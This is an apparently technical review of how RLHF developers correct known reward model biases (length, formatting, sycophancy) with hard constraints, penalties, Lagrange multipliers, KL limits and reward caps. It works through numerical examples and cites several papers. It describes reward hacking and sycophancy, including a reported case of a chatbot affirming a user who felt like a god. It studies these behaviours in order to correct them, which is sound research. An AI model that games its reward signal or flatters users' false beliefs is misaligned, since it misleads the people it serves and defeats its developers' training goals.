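# Hard constraints, penalties and retraining as corrections for known reward model biases

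## Known flaws in learned rewards and the places where they can be corrected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or good tone. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In this last step the language model is called the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt.

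A reward model's score approximates what people want, and some of its flaws are well known. Reward models often score a long answer above a short one of the same quality, lists and bold type above plain prose, and agreement with the user above a correction. A known bias is a feature of responses that developers have found the reward model overvalues or undervalues. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, count the exploitation of such surface features as the most common form of reward hacking, in which training raises the score while performance on the real objective gets worse. The effects have also reached users. Lambert recounts that after an April 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4o affirmed a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

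A developer who knows of a bias in a reward model can forbid the behavior it favors, penalize that behavior, or change the reward model so that the behavior no longer earns extra reward. How well any of these works depends on how the bias got into the score and how strongly training then optimizes for that score.

### How a rater's taste enters the score

A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Most reward models interpret these choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in score into a probability of winning:

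P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small layer that outputs one number to a language model, then adjusting the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, this means minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it.

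Under the same formula, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. If raters pick A over B 60% of the time, the fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, whatever their reason for picking it. If the two answers are equally accurate and A won because of its bullet points, those 0.41 points are indistinguishable from 0.41 points earned by accuracy.

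Length bias is the classic flaw in learned rewards. Raters who compare answers quickly may find the longer one more thorough or trustworthy, as Lambert notes, and sometimes it is. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) treat length as a confounder because it correlates with the content that raters care about and also sways their choices directly. A reward model can therefore fit the data fairly well by learning to prefer longer answers. They scored 4,000 responses with an ordinary reward model and found a strong correlation between score and length. A held-out test set may not expose this shortcut, since it comes from the same raters and contains the same correlation.

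*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) identifies which comparisons can lead a reward model to favor sycophancy, defined here as endorsing a false belief that the user has signaled. When a prompt contains such a belief, the possible responses are divided into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Only mixed pairs, with one response of each kind, can push the two groups' scores apart. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the gap between the groups' mean scores equals the average log-odds, over mixed pairs, that raters prefer the agreeing response.

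That average can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. Raters then favor agreement in most pairs and in 54% of all choices, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative (about −0.09), and so is the mean score gap. How often raters prefer agreement is therefore a poor guide to what the reward model has learned, and the model's scores are a better one. When Shapira and colleagues checked the scores of public reward models, they found a tilt toward agreement on a substantial minority of prompts.

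### What training does with a biased score

Training against the score alone would send the policy wherever the reward model's errors are largest. The standard objective therefore sets drift against reward:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y a response that the policy π produces, and π_ref the reference policy, usually the instruction-following model from which training starts. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In this case, it is the average, over responses the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows large when the policy concentrates on responses to which the reference assigns low probability. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Shen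 and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(κ · r(x, y)) / Z(x), with κ = 1/β

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The quantity κ is the optimization pressure. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for what is κ here.)

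An example with two responses shows how quickly the exponential amplifies a small bias. Suppose the reference policy gives a short answer 80% probability and a padded answer of the same quality 20%. Raters prefer the padded answer 60 to 40, so it scores 0.41 points higher, which is the log of the odds 3:2. The solution therefore multiplies the padded answer's odds by 1.5 raised to the power κ. With the raters' preference fixed at 60 to 40, the padded answer's share rises from 20% to 27% at κ = 1, to 65% at κ = 5 (a KL divergence of 0.49), and to 94% at κ = 10 (a divergence of 1.28). Published experiments use values of β that imply even more optimization pressure in theory, such as 0.05 in Shen and colleagues, though real training only approximates the exact solution and reward models differ in scale.

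Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies. Any correction that stretches, shrinks or caps the score therefore also changes the optimization pressure, even if the developer didn't intend it.

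When there are many possible responses, the outcome depends on the whole distribution of scores. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak optimization pressure, a behavior becomes more common exactly when its responses have the higher mean score under the reference policy. The shift is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behavior's share of responses under that policy, so a model that almost never endorses a given falsehood barely changes. Under strong pressure, the highest scores matter most. If a few agreeing responses score extremely high, sycophancy can fall under weak pressure and rise under strong pressure, even though the mean score favors correction. A developer who measured the bias in lightly trained policies could therefore wrongly conclude that further training would reduce sycophancy.

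Best-of-N is a simpler way to apply pressure, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The developer samples N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In the two-answer example, the padded answer wins whenever it appears in the sample, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8^N, or 67% for N = 5 and 93% for N = 12. These probabilities are close to those of the KL-regularized policy at κ = 5 and κ = 10. But best-of-N depends only on how the responses rank, not on the size of the gap between their scores. If raters had favored the padded answer by only 51 to 49, best-of-5 would still return it 67% of the time, while the KL-regularized policy at κ = 5 would produce it 23% of the time. For the same reason, a penalty has no effect under best-of-N in this example unless it is large enough to change which answer scores higher.

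Shapira and colleagues tested their account with best-of-N. They split prompts by whether agreeing or correcting responses had the higher mean reward, measured on responses from a different model, and then raised N. Sycophancy rose on prompts where agreeing responses had the higher reward and fell on the others. So the pressure amplifies whatever the scores already contain rather than favoring agreement as such, which is some reason to think that a correction to the scores could work.

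### How much of a bias is an error

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the true reward, on average, does not depend on it when the prompt and all other measured features are held fixed. Ink color, for example, would be a spurious feature in grading. If the true reward does depend on the feature, they call it structurally relevant.

Length is seldom irrelevant to quality, because a longer answer may include a step, a caveat or a second example that a shorter one leaves out. Lambert mentions Starling Beta, a chat model from March 2024 whose answers grew longer through RLHF in a way that did help its human raters. Formatting is similar, since numbered steps are useful in instructions for assembling a shelf but get in the way in a condolence letter. Agreement is the clearest case, since a model should agree with a user who says that Paris is the capital of France. The penalty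 that Shapira and colleagues derive therefore applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, because a flat penalty on agreement would teach the policy to contradict people who are right.

In the two-answer example, suppose the longer answer contains a caution that some readers need, and that raters would favor it 55 to 45 on content alone. About half of the 0.41-point gap then reflects content, and the other half is length bias. At κ = 10, the longer answer would have a probability of 65% under an unbiased reward, but 94% if the bias is left in place. The exponential magnifies an overestimate of the bias just as it magnifies the bias, so subtracting the full 0.41 points would return the longer answer to 20%, as though the caution had no value.

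Preference data alone cannot determine how the gap divides, because the same choices are consistent with more than one true reward. Lamparth and colleagues regard their two-way classification as conservative for this reason. Length will often count as structurally relevant merely because it correlates with quality in the responses at hand. A finer division needs additional evidence, such as reliable quality labels or an experiment that changes only length.

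Arithmetic problems allow an experiment of roughly that kind. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions averaging 171 words and had a model rewrite them to an average of 477 words while keeping the answers correct. They aim to remove the effect of length on the score only when correctness is fixed, so that a wrong answer never wins through wordiness alone. This target is sensible, but it relies on being able to pad a solution without adding anything, which is possible in school mathematics but not in advice or explanation. Nobody has an equally clean way to hold quality fixed for an essay on grief counseling, for example.

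### Places to intervene

Between the rater's choice and the finished policy there are five places where a developer can act.

| Place | What the developer changes | Example | Kind of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The comparisons, or who makes them | Someone other than the prompt's author compares the responses | Neither constraint nor penalty; it alters what the reward model learns |
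| Reward model | How the model learns or computes its score | Retraining on curated pairs; deleting an internal signal for length | Often a learned penalty in effect |
| Reward score | The number that reaches the training algorithm | A deduction per token; a ceiling on the score | The deduction is a penalty; the ceiling is neither, since it limits what a response can earn and forbids no response |
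| Response | What the policy may output | A cut-off at a fixed length; rejection of a wrong format | Hard constraint |
| Policy drift | The permitted distance from the reference policy | A higher β; a fixed limit on KL divergence | β is the weight of a penalty, the limit a hard constraint |

The example for preference data rests on a conjecture that Shapira and colleagues do not test. They suspect that raters favor agreement partly because those who hold a misconception reward answers that share it. If so, the effect should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, and giving the two jobs to different people should weaken it.

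Not every training method has all five places. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so a developer has no explicit score to cap or subtract from. The correction has to go into the data or the training loss.

In ordinary RLHF, though, several corrections tend to run at once. Shen and colleagues tested a change to the reward model in which a small second model absorbs the length signal during fitting and is discarded before the policy trains. The same runs clipped the normalized reward at 0.8, stopped responses at 512 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and held a KL coefficient of 0.05. The token limit caps response length however much the reward model rewards it, so results from such a run reflect the combined effect of the reward model change and the other settings.

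A hard constraint is a condition that the policy or the response must meet, regardless of how much reward breaking it would gain. A penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward, and enough reward can outweigh it. For example, a 512-token cut-off rules out a longer response however good it would be. With a penalty of 0.01 points per token, a hundred extra tokens increase the net reward if they raise the score by more than one point.

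Hard constraints and penalties can overlap. A penalty larger than any available reward works as a ban, but whether it is that large depends on the reward model's scale, which differs between models. A constraint on the policy's average behavior, in turn, is often implemented as a penalty. Shapira and colleagues require that, on prompts containing a false belief, the policy agree no more often than the reference policy does. Among the policies that meet this requirement, they look for the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result. Ordinary training produces that policy if λ points are subtracted from the reward whenever a response agrees, where λ, a Lagrange multiplier, is just large enough to meet the requirement. Because the requirement applies only to the average, the policy may still flatter a particular user if the reward is high enough.

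Most corrections also need a detector, which measures the unwanted feature. For length, a token count is enough and makes no errors. For agreement, the detector has to be a trained classifier or a judging model. If developers estimate the detector or the size of the deduction from data, the result is a learned penalty. Shapira and colleagues expect problems with detecting agreement, because people often imply a stance without stating it, a neutral reply can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement, and a policy trained to lower the detector's score may exploit its errors.

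### Three ways a correction goes wrong

Leakage occurs when the targeted bias survives in a form that the correction does not measure. If a teacher limits essays to five pages because markers have been overgrading long ones, students might narrow the margins and shrink the type to fit in more words. Similarly, if a penalty applies to the phrase "great question", a language model might open with "what a thoughtful point" instead.

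Correcting one bias in a reward model can push behavior toward another, which is called bias substitution. It can happen whenever the reward model overvalues several features and the developer corrects only one. Suppose markers overrate both long essays and jargon, and the teacher starts counting words. Essays get shorter, but students turn to jargon to impress the markers. Lamparth and colleagues produced a case of bias substitution in training, in which a length penalty shortened the responses and left the policy overconfident.

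A correction can go too far even when the reward has only one bias. If a teacher takes off a grade for every hundred words, students leave out evidence and their essays get worse. The bias may even reverse, so that a short essay with little substance scores higher than a sound long one. Fein and colleagues found this reversal in several recent reward models whose developers had curated the training data to reduce a preference for length.

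Lamparth and colleagues separate the last two failures more strictly. They compare the policy trained with the correction to the one trained without it, and ask whether true quality changed and whether any other spurious feature changed. They call the result overcorrection if quality fell and no other spurious feature changed, and substitution if another spurious feature changed and quality did not improve. If another spurious feature changed but quality improved, they call it a contaminated success, which a developer might well accept. Both questions concern the responses that the newly trained policy writes, whereas a corrected reward model is usually tested on its scores for a fixed set of responses (the audit distribution), most of which that policy might never produce.

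## How a constraint becomes a penalty, and when the two differ

A developer who finds a model's answers too long can require them to average no more than 200 words, or can deduct a little reward for every word. At a given optimization pressure, some size of deduction usually produces the same policy as the limit, and Lagrangian relaxation is the standard way to find it. This is useful because reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a reward and can't directly enforce a limit. But the right deduction changes with the pressure, so if the developer sets it once and then trains harder, the answers can end up far over the limit.

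### From a limit to a multiplier

Let A(x, y) measure the unwanted feature in response y to prompt x. It might be a word count, or a label that is 1 if the response agrees with a false belief and 0 otherwise. The developer's problem is to

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[A(x, y)] ≤ τ

where τ is the highest average the developer will accept. Lagrangian relaxation replaces the condition with a charge of λ points for each unit by which the average exceeds τ:

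L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · (E[A(x, y)] − τ), with λ ≥ 0

The solution pairs the policy that maximizes L with the λ that minimizes it. If a policy breaks the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound, so that policy is not the solution. If a policy stays strictly below the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0 and the penalty disappears. For any given λ, the term λτ is the same for every policy, so maximizing L is ordinary RLHF with the reward r − λA.

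In the earlier example of a short answer and a padded one, a 60–40 preference among raters raised the padded answer's share from 20% to 94% at κ = 10. If the developer will accept a share of 50%, a penalty of 0.27 points on the padded answer, about two-thirds of the 0.41-point gap in scores, lowers the share to that level. The developer can choose the 50% without knowing the reward model's scale, but 0.27 is the right penalty only for this reward model and this κ.

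Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) work out how the policy responds to changes in λ in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. For each λ, they take the highest L that any policy can reach, then differentiate that value with respect to λ. The first derivative is τ minus the average of A under the best policy for that λ. The second is κ times the variance of A under that policy, averaged over prompts. Because the second derivative is never negative, the average of A never rises as λ increases. A developer can therefore find the right λ by binary search, halving the range each time according to whether the average of A is above or below the limit.

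If every trial value needed its own training run, the search would be expensive. Most implementations instead adjust λ while the policy trains:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (average of A in the latest responses − τ))

Here α is a step size. The penalty grows while the responses break the limit and shrinks while they meet it, stopping at zero.

### Holding several rewards where they stop helping

Developers often build a reward by adding up several scores, each meant to capture one aspect of a good response. A score may track quality only up to a certain value, after which raising it further makes responses worse. Fixed weights are a clumsy way to hold each score at that value, because weights tuned for one length of training may be wrong for another. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023), which calls this value a proxy point, was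 an early attempt to solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line in everyday conversations. One score, METEOR, compared the wording of the model's line with the line a person had written. The other recorded whether a classifier found the same intent in both lines, such as informing or asking a question. To measure true quality, they averaged six other automatic metrics, three for wording and three for diversity. They chose these metrics so that pushing either score too far would lower the average, and did not try to model human judgment.

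To find the proxy points, they trained on each score alone, with no KL penalty, and found that quality rose and then fell. They also fitted a surface that predicted quality from both scores together. Because the scores are correlated, the surface peaked at a different point from the two separate turning points. They then used the proxy points differently in each of four variants of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF.

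| Variant | What training maximizes | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of both scores to their proxy points, with fixed weights | None | Lower quality than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| All-PPO | The weighted sum of the scores | Each score at or below its proxy point | Scores stayed below the points, but training was unstable and quality lower |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | Each score at or above its proxy point | Better than ordinary PPO; the intent score overshot |
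| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | Each score equal to its proxy point | Slightly the best at the end of training |

The two successful variants reverse the usual roles by treating the scores as conditions and closeness to the reference policy as the goal. In ξ-PPO, a multiplier can also turn negative, so a score above its proxy point counts against the response until it comes back down. Moskovitz and colleagues kept these multipliers between −1 and 1 by passing them through tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends.

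The comparison was reasonably fair, since ordinary PPO and PPO-SAT each got ten tuning runs, as many as the search for proxy points had used. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained three times as long without retuning, ξ-PPO held up better than ordinary PPO. Setting the thresholds 10% too low made quality level off early, and setting them 10% too high let training push the scores past the point where they were useful. Still, Moskovitz and colleagues used the same six metrics to set the thresholds and to judge the outcome. The result suggests that constraints make better use of a limited supply of trustworthy evaluations than fixed weights do, at least with two scores and a small model.

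A later test of ξ-PPO was less encouraging. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the method for a 7-billion-parameter policy, with a language model as the single reward model. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. They ran PPO several times to find where the gold score began to fall, and used the most conservative of those points as the threshold.

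They also replaced the tanh with plain clipping, which limits multipliers to the range −1 to 1. Their runs used large batches and so had few updates, and the tanh kept multipliers high for too long after the policy had met the constraint. The delay occurs because the tanh curve is nearly flat at its ends. If the underlying number has climbed to 3, the tanh returns 0.995, and the number must fall to 0.55 before the multiplier drops to 0.5. With clipping, the number starts at 1 and has to fall only to 0.5.

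The constraint kept the reward near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing, and response lengths varied more erratically than under any other method in the comparison. Many different policies earn the same average reward, and some are much better than others, so a turning point found along one training path may not hold on another. Dai and colleagues attribute the instability to the Lagrangian approach, but their changes to ξ-PPO, which they ran as a baseline for their own method, may have contributed.

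### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising

For their requirement that training not increase agreement with false beliefs, Shapira and colleagues derive the multiplier as a formula. Let p be the reference policy's rate of agreement on a given prompt. Let m1 be the mean of exp(κ × reward) among its agreeing responses, and m0 the same mean among its correcting responses. Ordinary RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by m1/m0. A penalty of λ on agreement multiplies them by exp(−κλ) as well, which gives

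odds of agreement = p/(1 − p) · (m1/m0) · exp(−κλ)

These odds return to p/(1 − p) when exp(κλ) equals m1/m0. The penalty is therefore

λ* = (1/κ) · log(m1/m0)

or zero if this comes out negative, in which case ordinary training already reduces agreement. The reference rate p has dropped out, so the penalty depends only on how the scores are distributed within the two groups.

Shapira and colleagues also show that any policy's shortfall from the best possible value of the RLHF objective equals β times its KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy. The policy that λ* produces has the smallest divergence of any policy that meets the requirement, so it also has the smallest shortfall. Because the penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward of every agreeing response, the ratio between the probabilities of a clear one and a muddled one doesn't change.

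This part of their work is theoretical. They did not train a model with the penalty, and they leave open whether such a minimal correction preserves more quality in practice than a cruder one.

### A fixed penalty under rising pressure

The κ in the formula has a practical consequence. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the scores follow a bell curve in each group. Agreeing responses score 0.5 points higher on average, and their scores are more spread out, with a variance of 1.5 against 1. For a bell curve with mean μ and variance v, the logarithm of the mean of exp(κ × reward) is κμ + κ²v/2. Subtracting one group's value from the other's gives

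λ* = (1/κ) · (0.5κ + 0.25κ²) = 0.5 + 0.25κ

At κ = 1, a penalty of 0.75 holds agreement at exactly 30%. The table shows the effect of keeping the same penalty as κ rises.

| κ | Agreement with no correction | Agreement with a fixed penalty of 0.75 | Penalty that holds agreement at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 30% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 76% | 41% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 95% | 66% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 99% | 90% | 1.50 |

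Cutting β to a quarter of its original value triples agreement between the first row and the last, even though the penalty and the reward model stay the same. A constraint would have doubled the penalty as β fell.

The difference in spread causes this. At low pressure, a penalty near 0.5 covers the gap between the averages. As pressure grows, the highest scores count for more, and the group with the wider spread has more of them. If both groups had the same variance, a penalty of 0.5 would be right at every κ. If the two variances were swapped, so that the correcting responses had the wider spread, λ* would be 0.5 − 0.25κ. It would reach zero at κ = 2, and beyond that ordinary training would reduce agreement without a penalty. The gap between the averages is 0.5 in all three cases, so a developer cannot tell from it whether a fixed penalty will become too weak.

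Real scores have a ceiling, so λ* cannot keep growing with κ as it does when scores follow a bell curve. Instead, it approaches the difference between the highest agreeing score and the highest correcting score. A cautious developer might set the penalty at that difference from the start, but the highest scores are the hardest to find by sampling. At κ = 4, the agreeing responses that contribute most to m1 score about 6 points, or nearly five standard deviations, above their group's average. In a bell curve, roughly one agreeing response in two million scores that high, so an estimate of λ* from a few thousand of the reference policy's responses would probably be too low.

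That is a concern for any method that computes λ in advance. Chittepu and colleagues do this without changing the model's parameters. They sample several responses from the reference policy for each of a small set of prompts, estimate λ from them, and use r − λA to choose among new responses. They regard this λ as exact for best-of-N, which seems too strong because λ depends on the pressure, and the pressure changes with N. The error may well be minor when N is small. A multiplier that the developer updates during training avoids the sampling problem because it is based on responses from the current policy.

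A large penalty chosen in advance can overcorrect. In the example, a penalty of 1.5 holds agreement at 30% when κ = 4 but lowers it to 17% when κ = 1. Lower agreement with false beliefs may be welcome, provided the detector doesn't mistake true beliefs for false ones. With a length penalty, the same overcorrection would remove useful content.

### Averages and single responses

An average limit of 200 words allows a policy to write 50 words half the time and 350 words the other half. Developers often want this flexibility for length, because some questions need a long answer. An average limit is less suitable when a single response can do harm.

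Averages over prompts can hide a similar imbalance. Shapira and colleagues note that computing a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation at scale, and that the results might not carry over to new prompts, so they also derive a single penalty that holds agreement at the reference rate on average. Suppose the reference policy agrees 30% of the time on two equally common kinds of prompt, and that at κ = 1 the prompt-by-prompt formula gives λ* = 1.5 for the first kind and 0 for the second. A single penalty of about 0.87 brings the overall average to the 30% limit. But the policy then agrees 45% of the time on the first kind and 15% on the second, so users who ask the first kind of question get more flattery than they did before training.

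A limit on every response corresponds to an infinite penalty. As λ grows, the probability of each forbidden response shrinks toward zero, while the allowed responses keep their relative probabilities. In the limit, this gives the ordinary RLHF policy with the forbidden responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. A finite penalty only approaches this policy. In the bell-curve example at κ = 4, reducing agreement to 1% requires a penalty of 2.44, and each further tenfold reduction in the odds requires another 0.58.

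Training algorithms cannot work with infinite numbers, so a developer must either block the response outside the reward or choose a finite number large enough to act as a ban. Dai and colleagues propose a method that uses a finite number. It targets tokens outside the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. If a model of that data gives a token a probability below one in 10,000, the method replaces the token's estimated future reward with −15. The replacement must be lower than any value an ordinary token could have, or it will discourage the token without ruling it out.

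A limit on a learned score can also fail because the score is only an estimate. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, consider a policy chosen to maximize one group's reward while giving another group at least a minimum average reward, with both rewards estimated from a fixed set of comparisons. They prove a high-probability bound on how far the second group's true average can fall below the minimum. They also describe a more conservative variant that certifies that the policy meets the minimum.

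The confidence in such results applies to the average, so a developer can be 95% sure that the average meets a limit even though many individual responses break it. Latham and Moharrami say that their guarantee does not cover single prompts, single responses or a change in the mix of prompts. They also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and warn that their confidence bound does not automatically apply to a neural reward model trained as a whole.

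A fixed threshold on a learned score is unreliable because comparisons don't determine the scores' zero point. Adding ten points to every response's score can turn a failure to meet the threshold into a success without changing any predicted preference. A requirement stated relative to the reference policy, such as an average score at least one point higher, avoids this problem. Fixed thresholds on word counts and agreement rates also avoid it, because those measures have a meaningful zero.

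### Limits that cannot be met

A finite multiplier λ exists if some policy can meet the limit with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition. Suppose a developer requires an average of 50 words from a model whose reference policy never writes fewer than 60. The model exceeds the limit at every update, so λ keeps rising. The penalty soon becomes much larger than the reward, and training favors brevity over everything else without ever reaching 50 words. Requiring zero agreement has a similar effect whenever the reference policy sometimes agrees, because the agreement rate falls to zero only as λ goes to infinity.

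Chittepu and colleagues prevent this by searching for λ only within a fixed range, and the bounds of −1 and 1 in ξ-PPO serve the same purpose. These bounds protect the training run, but once a multiplier reaches its maximum and stays there, the constraint has become a fixed penalty, and the policy may settle well outside the limit. Developers can therefore treat a multiplier stuck at its maximum as a warning.

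Moskovitz and colleagues tried to find proxy points automatically during a single training run. Their search tested a pair of thresholds, measured quality, and moved toward pairs that did better. It sometimes picked pairs that no policy could reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. They therefore started the search near the untrained model's own scores and stopped testing any pair after an eighth of the total training steps.

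Latham and Moharrami offer a check that a developer can make before training. The developer finds the response to each prompt with the highest estimated reward for the protected group, averages those rewards, and subtracts a margin for estimation error. If the result still exceeds the minimum, with high probability some policy can meet the minimum. For an upper limit on length, the equivalent check would average the length of the shortest response available for each prompt.

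### Multipliers that never settle

Even when a policy can meet the limit, the update rule may not bring it there. In the padded-answer example with κ = 10 and a limit of 50%, suppose the developer trains the policy to its optimum after every change in λ. With a step size of 0.2, λ climbs smoothly to 0.27. With a step size of 1, it jumps to 0.44 at the first update, which cuts the padded share to 16%. The next update lowers λ to 0.09, and the share rebounds to 85%. From there the share alternates indefinitely between about 86% and 14%, so it averages exactly 50% over time even though no single version of the policy is close to that limit.

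The danger grows with pressure, because a larger κ makes the policy react more sharply to a given change in λ. In the extreme case, with no KL term, the policy always pads if the penalty is below 0.41 and never pads if it is above, so no fixed penalty can single out an even mixture of the two. A constraint still can in principle. Moskovitz and colleagues similarly note that training with the multipliers fixed at their optimal values need not lead to the constrained solution.

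In practice, developers rarely train the policy to its optimum between updates to λ. They change both together, a little at a time, which can also cause oscillation. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a simple game in which one player picks x to raise the product xy and the other picks y to lower it. If each player follows the slope at the current point, the point (x, y) circles the solution, x = y = 0, and moves slightly farther from it at every step, however small the steps are.

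Unlike this game, RLHF with a KL penalty has a unique optimal policy for each λ. But L is still linear in λ, and Li and colleagues point out that the standard method in general guarantees convergence only for the average over all training steps. Moskovitz and colleagues saw both the multipliers and the scores swing widely during training with All-PPO. They add that these swings are especially likely when a threshold is in the middle of a score's range, and that averaging can hide them.

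Latham and Moharrami assume that a developer can solve for the best policy at each λ. This removes the circling, because only one number is left to search for. However, a neural network may not be able to represent that policy, and approaching it through training takes a long run for every value of λ tried. Li and colleagues instead keep updating the policy and λ together, but each step first predicts where both are heading and then updates them using the slope at the predicted point. They prove that the final policy then converges to the constrained solution, provided that some policy falls strictly within the limits, the rewards are bounded, and the reference policy gives every response some probability.

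The guarantee is weaker for an actual language model. The final policy comes within some distance of the solution, depending on the estimation error and how well the network can represent the ideal policy. A developer would still need to measure the feature in the final checkpoint before release, because the average over the training run can meet a limit that this checkpoint breaks.

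## KL limits and caps on the reward score

Limiting length or agreement requires a detector for that feature, but a developer can use a KL limit or a reward cap without one. A KL limit restricts how far training can move the policy from the reference policy, and a reward cap restricts how much reward a single response can earn. Because neither targets a particular flaw, both restrain everything that raises the reward score, including real quality. A known bias can persist under both limits if the reference policy already shows it often and it earns only moderate reward.

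### A penalty on drift and a budget for it

The KL term in standard RLHF is a penalty, so a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of drift. Developers can turn it into a limit by adjusting its coefficient, β, during training to hold the divergence near a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this as common practice. Developers can also stop training once the divergence reaches a fixed budget.

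A KL penalty and a KL limit have different effects when the scale of the reward changes. In the padded-answer example, a β of 0.2 gives the padded answer a 65% share at a KL divergence of 0.49. If a new reward model doubles the gap between the two answers' scores, the same β lets the share rise to 94%. A KL limit of 0.49 would keep it at 65%.

Best-of-N comes with a budget built in. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula

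KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which holds when no two responses tie. It gives 0.81 nats for N = 5 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000, where a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms. The scores don't appear in the formula, so rescaling the reward has no effect on the budget.

A known bias often uses very little of the divergence that a KL limit allows. If the reference policy shows some feature in a fraction p of its responses, a policy that always shows it and is otherwise unchanged has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the reference. Making padding universal takes 1.61 nats if it appears in 20% of reference responses, and making agreement universal takes 1.20 if it starts at 30%. A strange phrase that the reference produces once in a million responses would take 13.8. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a summarization policy with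 an ordinary KL penalty, and it ended 9.2 nats from its reference, which leaves ample room to pad every answer. Gao and colleagues also warn that a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially within a small KL limit.

### Which behaviors grow under pressure

Shapira and colleagues prove a general result about what the KL-regularized policy does more often than its reference. Let g(x, y) measure any behavior, such as agreeing with a false belief. Then for each prompt x,

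E_π[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(κ · r)) / Z(x)

The covariance is taken over the reference policy's responses, and Z(x) is the average of exp(κ · r) over the same responses. A behavior therefore becomes more common exactly when, among these responses, those that show it have a higher average exp(κ · r) than those that don't.

The proof starts from the trained policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(κ · r)/Z(x). Its average of g is therefore the reference average of g · exp(κ · r), divided by Z(x). Subtracting the reference average of g leaves the covariance of g and exp(κ · r) under the reference policy, divided by Z(x). In the padded-answer example at κ = 5, the short answer has a weight of 1 and the padded one a weight of 7.59. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.59 = 1.05 and Z is 2.32, so the share of padded answers rises by 45 percentage points, from 20%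 to 65%.

A KL limit changes only κ in this formula. It leaves the reward r and any bias in it unchanged, so a tighter limit just stops the policy earlier on the same path. Suppose that half of the reference policy's answers are accurate and, independently, a fifth are padded. Suppose also that accuracy adds one point to the score and padding adds 0.41.

| κ | Accurate answers | Padded answers | KL divergence (nats) |
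|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 88% | 36% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 99% | 65% | 1.14 |

Tightening the KL limit from 1.14 nats to 0.13 removes most of the padding but also about half of the gain in accuracy. Subtracting 0.41 points from the scores of padded answers at κ = 5 would leave accuracy at 99% and return padding to 20%. The KL limit is less precise here because it restricts drift toward accuracy as well as drift toward padding.

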